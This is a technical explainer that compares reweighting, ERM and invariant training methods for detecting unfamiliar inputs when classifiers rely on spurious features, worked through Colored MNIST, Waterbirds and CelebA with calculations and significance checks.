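Energy was the best of the three output-based scores on coloured digits with clean labels, at least under ERM. At ρ = 0.9, it accepted 30.5% of the unknown digits, compared with 43.0% for MSP and 38.1% for ODIN, a variant of MSP that slightly perturbs the image and rescales the logits before the softmax.

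### Noisy labels: accuracy close to the prediction

Zhang and Ranganath's dataset matches the worked example much more closely because its semantic cue is equally reliable. They measured accuracy on a balanced test set.

| ρ | Training | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | ERM | 75% | 69.7% |
| 0.7 | Reweighting | 75% | 73.9% |
| 0.9 | ERM | 50% | 48.9% |
| 0.9 | Reweighting | 75% | 75.9% |

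At ρ = 0.9, the prediction is close to the measured result for both classifiers. The ERM result also did not vary measurably between random seeds, as expected if every network classified the images by colour alone, because they would then all give the same answers on the same test set. The small departures from 50% and 75% probably arise because the finite test set does not have exactly the intended proportions.

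Puli and colleagues earlier found the same pattern on a similar dataset, which also used zeros and ones, with the digit predicting the label correctly 75% of the time and the colour 90%. They reversed the test set's colours instead of balancing the set. ERM classified 90% of held-out images correctly when the colours followed the training pattern and 10% when they were reversed. The reweighted classifier got 75% right in both cases, the most any classifier can achieve without using colour. All four figures match those in the worked example.

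A developer could easily choose the wrong classifier, because ERM looks better by 15 points on held-out data with the original correlation. Zhang and Ranganath's validation sets had the same correlation as their training sets, so it mattered that they chose among reweighted checkpoints using the reweighted loss.

At ρ = 0.7, ERM did worse than predicted. The digit was the more reliable cue, so an ideal predictor would have followed it whenever digit and colour disagreed. On a balanced test set they disagree in half of the images. In those images, following the digit gives the right answer 75% of the time and following the colour gives it 25% of the time. If the classifier follows the colour in a share s of these conflicts, its overall accuracy is

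$$0.75 - 0.25\,s$$

An accuracy of 69.7% implies that s is about 0.21, so ERM's prediction followed the less reliable cue in roughly one in five cases where the cues conflicted. This is probably because colour is easier to learn. A network can detect colour from a single bright pixel (Puli and colleagues used the most intense pixel as their measure of the nuisance), but it needs information about shape to tell a 0 from a 1.

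The example also assumed that the classifier learns the true probabilities, but with noisy labels this depends on when training stops. In one experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks trained on another noisy version of Colored MNIST until they made no errors on the training set. A network can only do this by memorising every flipped label, and its confidence on those images then no longer reflects how unreliably the digit predicts the label. Zhang and Ranganath's choice of checkpoint makes this memorisation less likely, because memorised labels don't improve predictions on validation images, where a different set of labels is flipped.

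### Detection improves, except with the energy score

Accuracy does not measure how well a classifier ranks known digits against unknown ones. At both values of ρ, the worked example predicts an AUROC of 50% for ERM and 100% after reweighting. Zhang and Ranganath plot their shared-nuisance results, which agree with the prediction in direction. Under ERM, detection with MSP gets worse as ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and reweighting improves it. ODIN and the maximum logit show the same pattern.

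The energy score deteriorates with ρ under ERM, as the other scores do, but it is the only one that reweighting does not improve on coloured digits. Zhang and Ranganath infer that reweighting makes the largest logit better at separating known from unknown digits, but that this separation disappears when the energy formula combines both logits. They could observe this difference because they gave their networks two logits. With a single logit, as is common for two-class problems, all the scores would have ranked the images identically.

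A short calculation shows how this can happen. Taking the logarithm of MSP and rearranging gives

$$-E(x) = \max_k f_k(x) \;-\; \log \text{MSP}(x)$$

For a given largest logit, negative energy is higher when the classifier is less confident. With two classes, the term added to the largest logit ranges from 0, when the classifier is certain, to 0.69, when it is evenly split between them. An unknown digit that leaves the classifier evenly split therefore gets the largest increase in negative energy, which makes it look more familiar.

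When a classifier is nearly certain about known digits, their largest logits are usually big enough for this bonus not to matter. But with noisy labels, a well-trained reweighted classifier should be only 75% confident even about a perfectly clear zero. The following logits are invented, but they are consistent with that level of confidence:

| Image | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Negative energy |
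|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known digit | 0.55 and −0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Unknown digit | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

MSP and the largest logit are both higher for the known digit, but negative energy is higher for the unknown digit. If the labels were clean, the known digit might have logits of 3 and −3. Its negative energy would then be about 3.0, and the unknown digit would be easy to reject.

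On this account, the noisy labels cause the exception. Two other findings support it, though neither is conclusive. Reweighting improved the energy score on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the image determines the label. Energy was also the best output-based score on Ming and colleagues' clean digits, though they did not reweight. Zhang and Ranganath did not vary the label noise, so the account remains untested.

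### How far the results carry over to photographs

Flipping a quarter of the labels makes colour informative even when the digit is known. When ρ = 0.9, a zero in the colour usual for class 1 is more likely to be labelled 1 than 0, so an ERM classifier minimises its training loss by following colour. Reweighting changes which predictor is best, and the networks learn the new one. This makes the dataset a good test of the theory. The highest achievable accuracy on balanced data is also known to be 75%, so a classifier's accuracy there directly measures its reliance on colour.

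For photographs of birds, the best predictor ignores the background even before reweighting, so reweighting can help only by changing what the network learns during training. Success on Colored MNIST, where the labels are noisy, is weak evidence that it will help with the photographs. The evidence that classifiers can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs is stronger, because Ming and colleagues observed this failure with clean labels.

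The confidence levels don't carry over to the bird images either. Because the digit labels are noisy, a good digit classifier must stay unsure about every known input, whereas a good bird classifier can be almost certain about most of its known inputs. Results that depend on the absolute size of the logits, such as the energy exception, may therefore be specific to this dataset. Zhang and Ranganath also blame the noisy labels for a separate setback with feature-based detection.

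Some practical tasks resemble the noisy digits more than the birds. For example, a scan may not fully determine a diagnosis, and two doctors may label the same scan differently. The classifier's confidence in known cases should then be moderate, and the choice between MSP and energy could matter as much as it did here.

Neither founding study tested reweighting on coloured digits with clean labels, which would have separated the effect of the correlation from the effect of the noise. SpuCo, a newer software package of datasets for research on spurious correlations, makes that experiment easy to set up. It includes a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds and adjustable settings for label noise and for how easily a network can learn the colour. Raising the noise from zero to 25% at a fixed ρ would show whether reweighting helps when the digit is a perfect cue, and at what noise level the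 energy score stops benefiting from it.

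## Waterbirds: birds, backgrounds and empty landscapes

The Waterbirds experiments test reweighting on photographs, in which the bird always determines the label.

### How the images are made

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing image collections, CUB and Places. CUB contains bird photographs labelled by species, with masks that mark which pixels belong to the bird. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. All other species count as landbirds. A script cuts out each bird along its mask and pastes it onto a scene from Places, a large collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

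Because the script assigns the backgrounds, an experimenter can set the strength of the correlation. The original version put 95% of each class on its usual background, while the two founding studies generated new versions at ρ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In the original test set, half of each class is on water and half on land, so the rare groups have enough birds to measure. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set in the same way, but acknowledge that it would be skewed in a typical application.

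The original training set has far fewer waterbirds than landbirds. Its 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of its waterbirds, so about 1,100 of the 4,795 images, or 23%, show waterbirds. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would be right for more than three quarters of the training images.

### An unknown input with no object in it

For shared-nuisance OOD inputs, Ming and colleagues used photographs of land and water from Places with no bird pasted onto them, rather than images of another object, such as a boat on a lake. Zhang and Ranganath did the same, and later work kept the convention. Zohrabi and colleagues also test on Places scenes, and *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) formally defines the object in such an image as the empty set.

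An image of an empty lake isolates the effect of the background because it contains no object that could resemble a bird. If a classifier is confident about a boat on a lake, the cause could be the water or some resemblance between the boat and a bird. The empty lake is the "no cue" case of the worked example, in which reweighting reduced the classifier's confidence to 0.50.

The empty-landscape test is also a favourable case for reweighting. A detector can reject an empty lake as long as the classifier's confidence falls when the bird is missing. Unlike a decoy duck, the lake has no features that the classifier could mistake for a bird's. However, a scene containing an unfamiliar object could be easier to reject than an empty one, because the object hides part of the familiar background and adds unfamiliar features. The Waterbirds results therefore apply most directly to cases like a wildlife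 camera that has photographed an empty scene, and less directly to one that has photographed an unknown animal.

Some of the supposedly empty scenes may contain birds. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) regenerated Waterbirds and discarded background photographs that contained birds, because they add label noise. An image of a sparrow pasted onto a lake with gulls is labelled "landbird" but shows both kinds of bird. Without the sparrow, the same photograph would count as an OOD input, and a detector that accepted it because it recognised the gulls would get a false positive. Neither founding study describes such a filter. If 4% of the test scenes contained birds and scored like ordinary bird images, even an otherwise perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 98%. Stray birds could therefore lower AUROC by a few points, but they would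 affect ERM and reweighted classifiers alike.

### How ERM classifiers respond to empty scenes

Ming and colleagues trained ERM classifiers at three correlation strengths and used the energy score for detection. The ± figures in the table are standard deviations over four runs. The new-nuisance columns are averages over SVHN, which contains house numbers, and LSUN and iSUN, which contain other kinds of scenes.

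| ρ | FPR95, empty scenes | AUROC, empty scenes | FPR95, new-nuisance | AUROC, new-nuisance | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 88.5% ± 4.8 | 19.2% | 92.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 81.0% ± 4.5 | 37.4% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% ± 12.5 | 79.8% ± 8.4 | 51.3% | 86.8% | 94.7% |

Detection of empty scenes gets worse as the correlation grows, but the evidence is weaker than for coloured digits. FPR95 rises by 14.5 points between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9. With four runs at each setting, the standard error of that difference is about 8.8 points, so the rise is only 1.6 standard errors. FPR95 does not visibly change between ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9.

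The most surprising result is in the first row, where the detector accepts 60% of the empty scenes even with no correlation, compared with 5% of the unknown digits in Ming and colleagues' experiment on coloured digits. Most of the errors at ρ = 0.9 would therefore probably occur without any spurious correlation, so we shouldn't expect reweighting to remove them. One likely reason for the high rate is that much of each training image is scenery, so an empty scene closely resembles it.

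The correlation has a clearer effect on new-nuisance inputs, which share no background with the birds. FPR95 on iSUN rises from 19.7% to 57.4%, an increase of about four standard errors. The gap between the two kinds of OOD input is widest, at 41 points, when the background does not predict the label, and it shrinks to 23 points as the correlation grows. This complicates Zhang and Ranganath's inference that shared-nuisance inputs are harder because the classifier relies on the background.

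The birds may be part of the explanation. Between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, FPR95 on new-nuisance inputs nearly doubles while AUROC hardly changes, as we would expect if a small share of the birds, perhaps those on unusual backgrounds, got lower scores and so lowered the threshold.

Ming and colleagues also found that, on average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". The figure for water is stronger evidence that the classifiers relied on the background, because "landbird" is by far the more common class. A classifier that ignored the background and always chose the more common class would label every scene "landbird". The classifiers labelled only 19.3% of the land scenes "waterbird", and stray birds in the photographs are unlikely to explain much of the difference between that figure and the 93.9% for water scenes.

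These shares show which label the classifier chose but don't measure its confidence. A classifier that gave every lake a 51% chance of being a waterbird would label all of them "waterbird", but MSP could still separate them easily from clear photographs of birds. The detection scores show that the actual classifier's confidence was often high. They also depend little on which output-based score is used. At ρ = 0.7, AUROC was 79.2% with MSP and 81.0% with both ODIN and energy.

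### Reweighting at ρ = 0.7

Zhang and Ranganath give exact figures for one comparison between ERM and reweighting on empty scenes, at ρ = 0.7 with the energy score. ERM had an AUROC of 82.1% with a standard error of 1.55 points, and the reweighted classifier had 86.9% with a standard error of 1.59, each over four seeds. (Group DRO, the best of the alternatives that Ming and colleagues tried on this task, gained 2 points over their own ERM baseline.)

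The gap is 4.7 points. If the runs are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.55^2 + 1.59^2} \approx 2.2$$

so the gap is about 2.1 standard errors. Zhang and Ranganath call the improvement statistically significant, without naming a test. Whether it passes the usual 5% level depends on the test. A normal approximation requires 1.96 standard errors, which this gap exceeds. But four runs per method give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a two-sided t-test that allows for this requires 2.45. It gives a p-value of about 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 10 points.

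A paired test could be stronger if each seed was used once with ERM and once with reweighting. Some seeds might produce high scores for both methods, and comparing scores within each seed would cancel that shared variation. With four pairs, the difference would be significant at the 5% level if the two methods' scores had a correlation above about 0.55. Checking this requires the individual scores, because the correlation can't be calculated from the means and standard errors alone.

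Zhang and Ranganath's plots show that reweighting also improves detection with MSP, ODIN and the maximum logit, at both ρ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.9. These three scores and the energy score all come from the same logits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. Still, it makes it unlikely that the improvement is specific to the energy formula, which was the one exception on coloured digits.

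The gain, if real, is moderate. After reweighting, a random bird image still scores as less familiar than a random empty landscape about 13% of the time.

### Two changes in one set of weights

On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath's weights removed the correlation between bird type and background and also gave the two classes equal total weight. Either change could make the classifier less confident about a landscape with no bird.

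A short calculation, like the worked example, separates them. Suppose 23% of the training birds are waterbirds, and a classifier that finds no bird uses only the background and the class frequencies. Without reweighting, the odds of "landbird" start at 77 to 23. A land background multiplies these odds by ρ/(1 − ρ), and a water background divides them by the same factor.

| Training | Empty water scene | Empty land scene |
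|---|---|---|
| ERM, ρ = 0.5 | 0.77 landbird | 0.77 landbird |
| ERM, ρ = 0.7 | 0.59 landbird | 0.89 landbird |
| ERM, ρ = 0.9 | 0.73 waterbird | 0.97 landbird |
| Reweighted by p(y)/p(y\|z) only | 0.77 landbird | 0.77 landbird |
| Reweighted, classes also balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At ρ = 0.7, breaking the correlation without balancing the classes would lower the confidence in land scenes from 0.89 to 0.77 but raise it in water scenes from 0.59 to 0.77. Only the balanced weights lower both to 0.50. Real networks won't match these numbers closely, but the calculation suggests that some of the 4.7-point gain could come from balancing the classes rather than from breaking the spurious correlation. Class imbalance may also help explain why Ming and colleagues' detector did so badly at ρ = 0.5, where the background doesn't predict the class but the classes are still imbalanced.

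A third classifier, trained with weights that balance the classes and keep the correlation, would show how much each change contributes, but Zhang and Ranganath do not report one. Undersampling, which they also tried, can't separate the two effects because it both balances the classes and removes the correlation.

### Accuracy and detection do not always improve together

Zhang and Ranganath measure robustness by accuracy on a balanced test set, and report that reweighting improves both accuracy and detection. Average accuracy rose in five of their six comparisons across the three tasks. The exception is Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7, the setting of their main numerical result. The last column of the table shows each difference divided by its standard error, again assuming the runs are independent.

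| Measure on Waterbirds | ρ | ERM | Reweighting | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 0.7 | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 0.9 | 89.4% | 90.9% | 2.6 |
| AUROC, house numbers, MSP | 0.7 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 0.1 |
| AUROC, house numbers, MSP | 0.9 | 91.5% | 96.3% | 4.6 |
| AUROC, empty scenes, energy | 0.7 | 82.1% | 86.9% | 2.1 |

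At ρ = 0.9, accuracy and detection improve together, as Zhang and Ranganath claim. The improvement on house numbers is statistically much clearer than their headline result. House numbers have no familiar background for the classifier to rely on, so the gain probably comes from a change in the birds' scores. Under ERM, birds on unusual backgrounds get low confidence scores that overlap with those of the house numbers. Reweighting gives those birds more influence in training, which should raise their scores.

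At ρ = 0.7, only the detection of empty scenes improves. This is compatible with a link between robustness and detection, because accuracy is a coarse measure of robustness. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.7 ruined detection without lowering accuracy. Similarly, reweighting here could have lowered the classifier's confidence on empty scenes while barely changing its answers for birds.

That explanation fits the theory, whose guarantee concerns log loss, not accuracy. A fairer test would compare the two classifiers' average log loss on balanced data, or their confidence on birds in the rare groups. Zhang and Ranganath report neither for Waterbirds, so it remains possible that class balancing improved the detection of empty scenes without making the classifier more robust to a change of background.

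### The same script, different datasets

Two datasets called "Waterbirds at ρ = 0.9" can contain different images, because the generation script randomly chooses which birds go onto the unusual background and which scene each bird gets. Sagawa and colleagues warn in their code's instructions that rerunning the script will not recreate the images they distribute, because the random seeds differ.

After collecting their main results, Zhang and Ranganath generated Waterbirds again with other seeds because their ERM scores were quite different from those of Ming and colleagues, and they wanted to try to reproduce the earlier numbers. The ERM scores changed drastically between versions, although the script, the correlation and the training method were the same. They then tested three additional seeds in full. Absolute scores again varied widely, but reweighting still improved output-based detection.

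The small size of the rare groups may be one reason for the variation. At ρ = 0.9, a dataset of the original size has only about 110 waterbirds on land, against about 3,300 landbirds on land. To balance these two groups, reweighting has to give each image in the smaller group about 30 times the weight of an image in the larger one. Changing the seed changes which birds and forests appear in those images, and a few unusual ones can then have a large effect on training. The weights can't fully explain the variation, because ERM's scores also varied and ERM doesn't give rare images extra weight. A new seed also changes the test birds' backgrounds and therefore their scores, which the empty scenes' scores have to stay below.

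This finding affects the main comparisons in different ways. Comparing ERM with reweighting at one value of ρ is fairly reliable, since both classifiers can train on the same images and the result went in the same direction for every seed in the full test. If reweighting made no difference, it would still come out ahead on all four datasets (the original and the three additional ones) by chance about one time in sixteen.

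The size of the gain is less certain. Zhang and Ranganath do not say whether the four seeds behind the 4.7-point gap varied the training runs or the datasets. If they varied only the training runs, the standard errors leave out variation between datasets, and the gap could be considerably larger or smaller on a newly generated version of the dataset. For the same reason, the similarity between the two studies' ERM scores in this comparison, 82.1% and 81.0%, may be a coincidence.

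Comparisons between different values of ρ are the most vulnerable to chance, because both studies generated a separate dataset for each correlation strength. Some of the decline between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 could therefore come from random differences between the datasets. An experimenter could reduce this problem by giving every bird one fixed water scene and one fixed land scene, then raising ρ by switching a few birds at a time to their usual background. Most images would stay the same from one correlation strength to the next, and repeating the series with several seeds would show how much the remaining random choices matter.

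## CelebA: hair colour, gender and bald men

Both founding studies also tested this idea on CelebA, a collection of unaltered celebrity portraits labelled for attributes such as hair colour, gender and baldness. They trained classifiers to recognise a hair colour, with gender as the nuisance, and used photographs of bald people as shared-nuisance OOD inputs. A bald man has a familiar gender but no hair to classify, so the detector should reject his photograph.

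### Two hair-colour tasks

Ming and colleagues trained classifiers to separate grey hair from non-grey hair. In their training set, 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men and 82.9% of the others were women, so ρ was about 0.83. Zhang and Ranganath followed Sagawa and colleagues and separated blond from non-blond hair. Most of the blond people in their data were women, and most of the others were men. A classifier that relies on gender will therefore label a bald man "grey" in the first task and "non-blond" in the second.

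For the blond task, Zhang and Ranganath used 5,548 training images at every correlation strength, the most possible without duplicates. Zohrabi and colleagues later built a version of the same size and reported the number of images in each group. The weights below are calculated from those counts.

| Group | Images at ρ = 0.5 | Images at ρ = 0.9 | Weight at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 1,387 | 2,474 | 0.56 |
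| Blond men | 1,387 | 296 | 4.7 |
| Non-blond men | 1,387 | 2,468 | 0.56 |
| Non-blond women | 1,387 | 310 | 4.5 |

The two classes are almost exactly equal in size, so the weights break the correlation without also rebalancing the classes. This makes CelebA a cleaner test of reweighting than Waterbirds. The weights are also less extreme: an image from a rare group counts about eight times as much as one from a common group, compared with about 30 times for the rarest group in Waterbirds.

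### Bald men and unrelated images

The table gives Ming and colleagues' results for ERM classifiers with the energy score on the grey-hair task. The unrelated images contain no faces and come from the same three sets that they used for Waterbirds.

| Test images | FPR95, ρ ≈ 0.83 | FPR95, ρ = 0.7 | AUROC, ρ ≈ 0.83 | AUROC, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald men | 71.3% | 70.2% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
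| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.9% | 15.5% | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 17.4% | 15.3% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.6% | 5.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |

Lowering the correlation reduced FPR95 for bald men by only 1.1 points, half the standard error of the difference. Four runs at each setting can't establish such a small effect, though Ming and colleagues count it as further evidence that a stronger correlation harms detection. They didn't test correlations below 0.7 because the training set would have become too small. Without an uncorrelated baseline, we can't tell how much of the 71.3% comes from the correlation. Zhang and Ranganath include ρ = 0.5 in their plots for the blond task, where output-based detection gets worse as the correlation grows.

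On average, the classifiers labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey", which is better evidence of a shortcut. But they had learned more than how to recognise men, since they reached 95.8% accuracy on data like the training set, where gender alone would give about 83%. They seem to use the hair when there is some and rely on other cues when there is none.

Gender may not be the only such cue. Bald men and grey-haired people both tend to be older, so the classifiers could also be using wrinkles to predict "grey", and some of the men labelled bald may have grey hair at the sides. Reweighting by gender would not remove either effect. Testing the same classifiers on young men whose hats hide their hair would help to separate the effect of gender from that of age.

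The AUROC of 82.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because every unknown face belongs to a man. Suppose half of the known faces are women, and a score only ranks women above men. Every woman would outrank every bald man, and all the men would tie. AUROC would then be 75% and FPR95 would be 100%, even though the score contains no information about hair.

The choice of score mattered more here than on Waterbirds. AUROC for bald men was 68.2% with MSP, 75.2% with ODIN and 82.0% with energy. The overall level of the logits, which MSP ignores, must have carried some information about how unfamiliar the bald men were.

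### What reweighting changed

Reweighting improved accuracy more clearly on CelebA than on Waterbirds. The table gives Zhang and Ranganath's results for the blond task, and its last column assumes that the runs are independent.

| Measure on CelebA | ρ | ERM | Reweighting | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 0.7 | 89.1% | 90.2% | 2.6 |
| Accuracy, balanced test set | 0.9 | 84.7% | 89.0% | 8.4 |
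| AUROC, house numbers, MSP | 0.7 | 94.5% | 94.4% | −0.1 |
| AUROC, house numbers, MSP | 0.9 | 94.1% | 93.2% | −0.4 |

Raising ρ from 0.7 to 0.9 cost ERM 4.5 points of accuracy but cost the reweighted classifiers only 1.2.

Zhang and Ranganath plot the detection results for bald people but don't list the values. In the plots, reweighting improves detection with MSP, maximum logit, ODIN and energy. Accuracy and detection therefore improved together, as their argument predicts, even at ρ = 0.7.

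Reweighting left house numbers about as easy to detect as before, so there is no sign of the rise in known inputs' scores that probably helped on Waterbirds. The improvement for bald people is therefore more likely to come from the classifier being less confident about their photographs than from higher scores for known faces. This evidence is only indirect, because the scores of the house numbers may have changed too.

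### Near chance in a 2025 benchmark

Zohrabi and colleagues compared twelve detection methods on the blond task at ρ = 0.9. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on other images and did not retrain it on faces, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the founding studies. Their own method, SPROD, performed best. It measures an input's distance to the average features of subgroups within each class.

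| Method | AUROC, bald men | FPR95, bald men | AUROC, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.0% | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Energy | 45.4% | 98.6% | 75.4% |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 54.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.8% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| SPROD | 61.6% | 93.7% | 100.0% |

Three of these methods separated faces from unrelated images perfectly, to the precision reported, but failed to flag more than nine in ten images of bald men as unfamiliar. A developer who tested only on unrelated images would miss this failure.

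Output-based scores did worse than chance, so they usually rated a bald man as more familiar than a known face. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten pretrained networks, and the AUROC of MSP on bald men ranged from 30.4% to 47.6%. The lowest figure came from ConvNeXt-B, one of the two networks they found best overall. Its better features did not help with bald men, although they made the empty landscapes in the Waterbirds test easier to detect. MSP had an AUROC of 88.1% there with ConvNeXt-B, compared with 62.3% with ResNet-50.

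### Why "non-blond" fits a bald man

The definition of the classes may explain the below-chance results. "Non-blond" covers black, brown, red and grey hair, and the simplest way to recognise it is by the absence of blond hair. A bald man also has no blond hair, so he is literally non-blond, and the classifier can confidently label him that way without using his gender.

A variant of the earlier worked example shows the effect of reweighting. Suppose the classifier judges hair only by whether blond hair is present, and this test is right 95% of the time, which gives odds of 19 to 1. At ρ = 0.9, gender multiplies the odds by 9. A bald man's lack of blond hair and his gender both favour "non-blond", so ERM gives odds of 19 × 9 = 171 to 1 for that class.

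| Photograph | ERM confidence | Confidence after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Known face, hair and gender agree | 0.994 | 0.95 |
| Known face, hair and gender conflict | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Bald man | 0.994 | 0.95 |

On a balanced test set, hair colour and gender agree for half of the known faces. Under ERM, the detector scores a bald man as equally familiar as that half and more familiar than the rest, so AUROC is 25%. After reweighting, it scores him the same as every known face, and AUROC is 50%. Reweighting works as intended, but the detector still can't tell bald men from known faces. In the earlier example, the same change raised AUROC to 100% because a boat gave no evidence for either class.

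Real networks probably fall somewhere between the two examples, since they can also learn what dark hair looks like. In the grey-hair task, the absence of grey hair should point to "non-grey" while gender points to "grey", so the two cues should partly cancel and leave the classifier less confident about bald men. That fits the higher AUROC of MSP in Ming and colleagues' experiment (68.2% against 46.0%), although the network and the training also differed. However, this explanation does not fit the labels the classifiers assigned. If missing grey hair were the stronger cue, they would have labelled most bald men "non-grey", but they labelled 86.5% of them "grey".

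One could test this explanation by replacing "non-blond" with a class with features of its own, such as black hair, while keeping the correlation with gender the same. If the catch-all class is the cause, bald men should become easier to detect, and reweighting should help more.

### One attribute apart

Even with better classes, bald men would still be hard to flag because their photographs resemble the training images in almost everything except the hair. They show faces in the usual pose and framing, often of people who could plausibly belong to either class. In Ming and colleagues' experiment, a detector using the Mahalanobis distance computed over all layers accepted 2.3% of unrelated images as familiar, but 78.8% of images of bald men. Their plot of the network's features shows the bald men between the two classes and partly overlapping them, while house numbers form a separate cluster.

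Gender is also harder to isolate than a background. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath got similar results when they replaced the background label with the outer border of the image, because the bird and the scenery mostly occupy different pixels. Cropping would not isolate gender, which shows in the jaw, beard, make-up and hair. A classifier has to use the hair's colour while ignoring its length. In the blond task, a separate model could predict gender from the network's features almost as well after reweighting as before.

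Label noise, which Zohrabi and colleagues name as a known weakness of CelebA, adds to the problem. Lighting and dye make hair colour ambiguous, and even the reweighted classifiers misclassified about one in ten known faces on the balanced test set. If half of those faces get low scores, a threshold that accepts 95% of known faces will fall among those scores, and the detector will accept a bald man who scores above the hardest known faces. Errors in the baldness labels would also lower the measured AUROC. If one in ten of the "bald" test images showed a man with ordinary hair who scored like any known face, an otherwise perfect detector would have an AUROC of 95%.

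The training data may already contain bald men, which would be a more serious problem. A bald man is correctly labelled "not blond", and none of the three papers describes removing such images from the known classes. If one in twenty of the 2,468 non-blond men at ρ = 0.9 were bald, the classifier would learn from about 120 examples that bald men belong to a known class, and reweighting by gender would not undo that.

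Contamination of this kind might also explain an odd result from Zohrabi and colleagues. On CelebA, SPROD and the method based on nearby training examples both detected bald men better when they used a small sample of the training images than when they used all of them. A smaller sample would contain fewer bald men, but also fewer men with hair who resemble a given bald man, so the result could occur without contamination. Repeating the comparison after removing every image labelled "bald" from the known classes would help to distinguish the two explanations.

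## Group DRO and invariant training: why methods with the same aim helped little

Before Zhang and Ranganath proposed reweighting for detection, Ming and colleagues tested five other training methods meant to discourage a classifier from relying on the background. None of them detected shared-nuisance inputs clearly better than ERM. Ming and colleagues concluded that detecting these inputs is hard even for classifiers trained to be invariant. Zhang and Ranganath attribute the poor results to the way the experiment divided up the training data.

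### What the five methods optimise

With $P_g$ for the distribution of images in group g and ℓ for the loss of a classifier with parameters θ, the worst-group objective of group DRO is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The largest group loss equals the largest possible weighted average of the group losses, because the average is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The algorithm can therefore train on a weighted average and adjust the weights as it goes.

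The other four methods divide the training data into environments, which are subsets collected under different conditions, such as photographs from different places. They assume that a link between input and label that holds in every environment is more likely to be genuine. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features Φ such that a single classifier w on top of them is the best possible one in every environment at once. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment e, the objective is

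$$\min_{\Phi, w} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} R^e(\Phi, w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(\Phi, w') \;\text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve directly, so Ming and colleagues used a common approximation. It adds a penalty whenever multiplying all the outputs by a constant would lower the loss in some environment.

Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in loss between environments. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) train the features so that a second network cannot predict from them which environment an image came from. The conditional version, CDANN, applies the same requirement within each class.

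### The detection results

Ming and colleagues trained all five on Waterbirds at ρ = 0.7 and on the grey-hair task at ρ ≈ 0.83, then measured detection with the energy score. The ± figures are standard deviations over four runs.

| Training | AUROC, empty scenes | FPR95, empty scenes | AUROC, bald men | FPR95, bald men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.0% ± 4.5 | 74.2% | 82.0% ± 2.6 | 71.3% |
| IRM | 81.3% ± 5.2 | 72.4% | 82.7% ± 3.3 | 70.1% |
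| Group DRO | 82.9% ± 4.6 | 70.8% | 83.4% ± 3.1 | 68.8% |
| REx | 81.3% ± 5.0 | 73.8% | 81.9% ± 3.2 | 72.4% |
| DANN | 81.1% ± 6.2 | 72.8% | 82.3% ± 9.9 | 70.0% |
| CDANN | 82.1% ± 3.5 | 72.4% | 82.9% ± 4.6 | 69.9% |

Group DRO had the highest AUROC on both tasks, but its lead over ERM was only about 0.6 standard errors on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA. Gains over ERM are also small in ordinary classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared fourteen algorithms on seven benchmarks of known classes in new settings, and none beat a well-tuned ERM by more than one point.

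However, the experiment was too small to show that the methods fail. On Waterbirds, the difference between ERM and group DRO has a standard error of 3.2 points. A true gain of 4.7 points, the size Zhang and Ranganath report for reweighting, would be only 1.5 standard errors and could easily have gone unnoticed.

It is also unclear whether reweighting did better than group DRO. Zhang and Ranganath put their result in the same table as the earlier ones but did not train the other methods themselves. Reweighting gained 4.7 points over the ERM baseline in its study, and group DRO gained 2.0 over the baseline in its own. The difference between those gains is about 2.8 points with a standard error of 3.9, so the dispute over why the five methods failed is partly about a difference that may not exist.

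### How an invariant classifier can still use the background

Ming and colleagues offer a theorem to explain their results. It concerns a simplified model in which the label y is 1 or −1 and every image consists of two sets of features with Gaussian noise:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\, \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The semantic features $z_{\text{inv}}$ behave the same way in every environment. The nuisance features $z_e$ also depend on the label, but their mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ change between environments. A method such as IRM should detect that change and discard the nuisance features.

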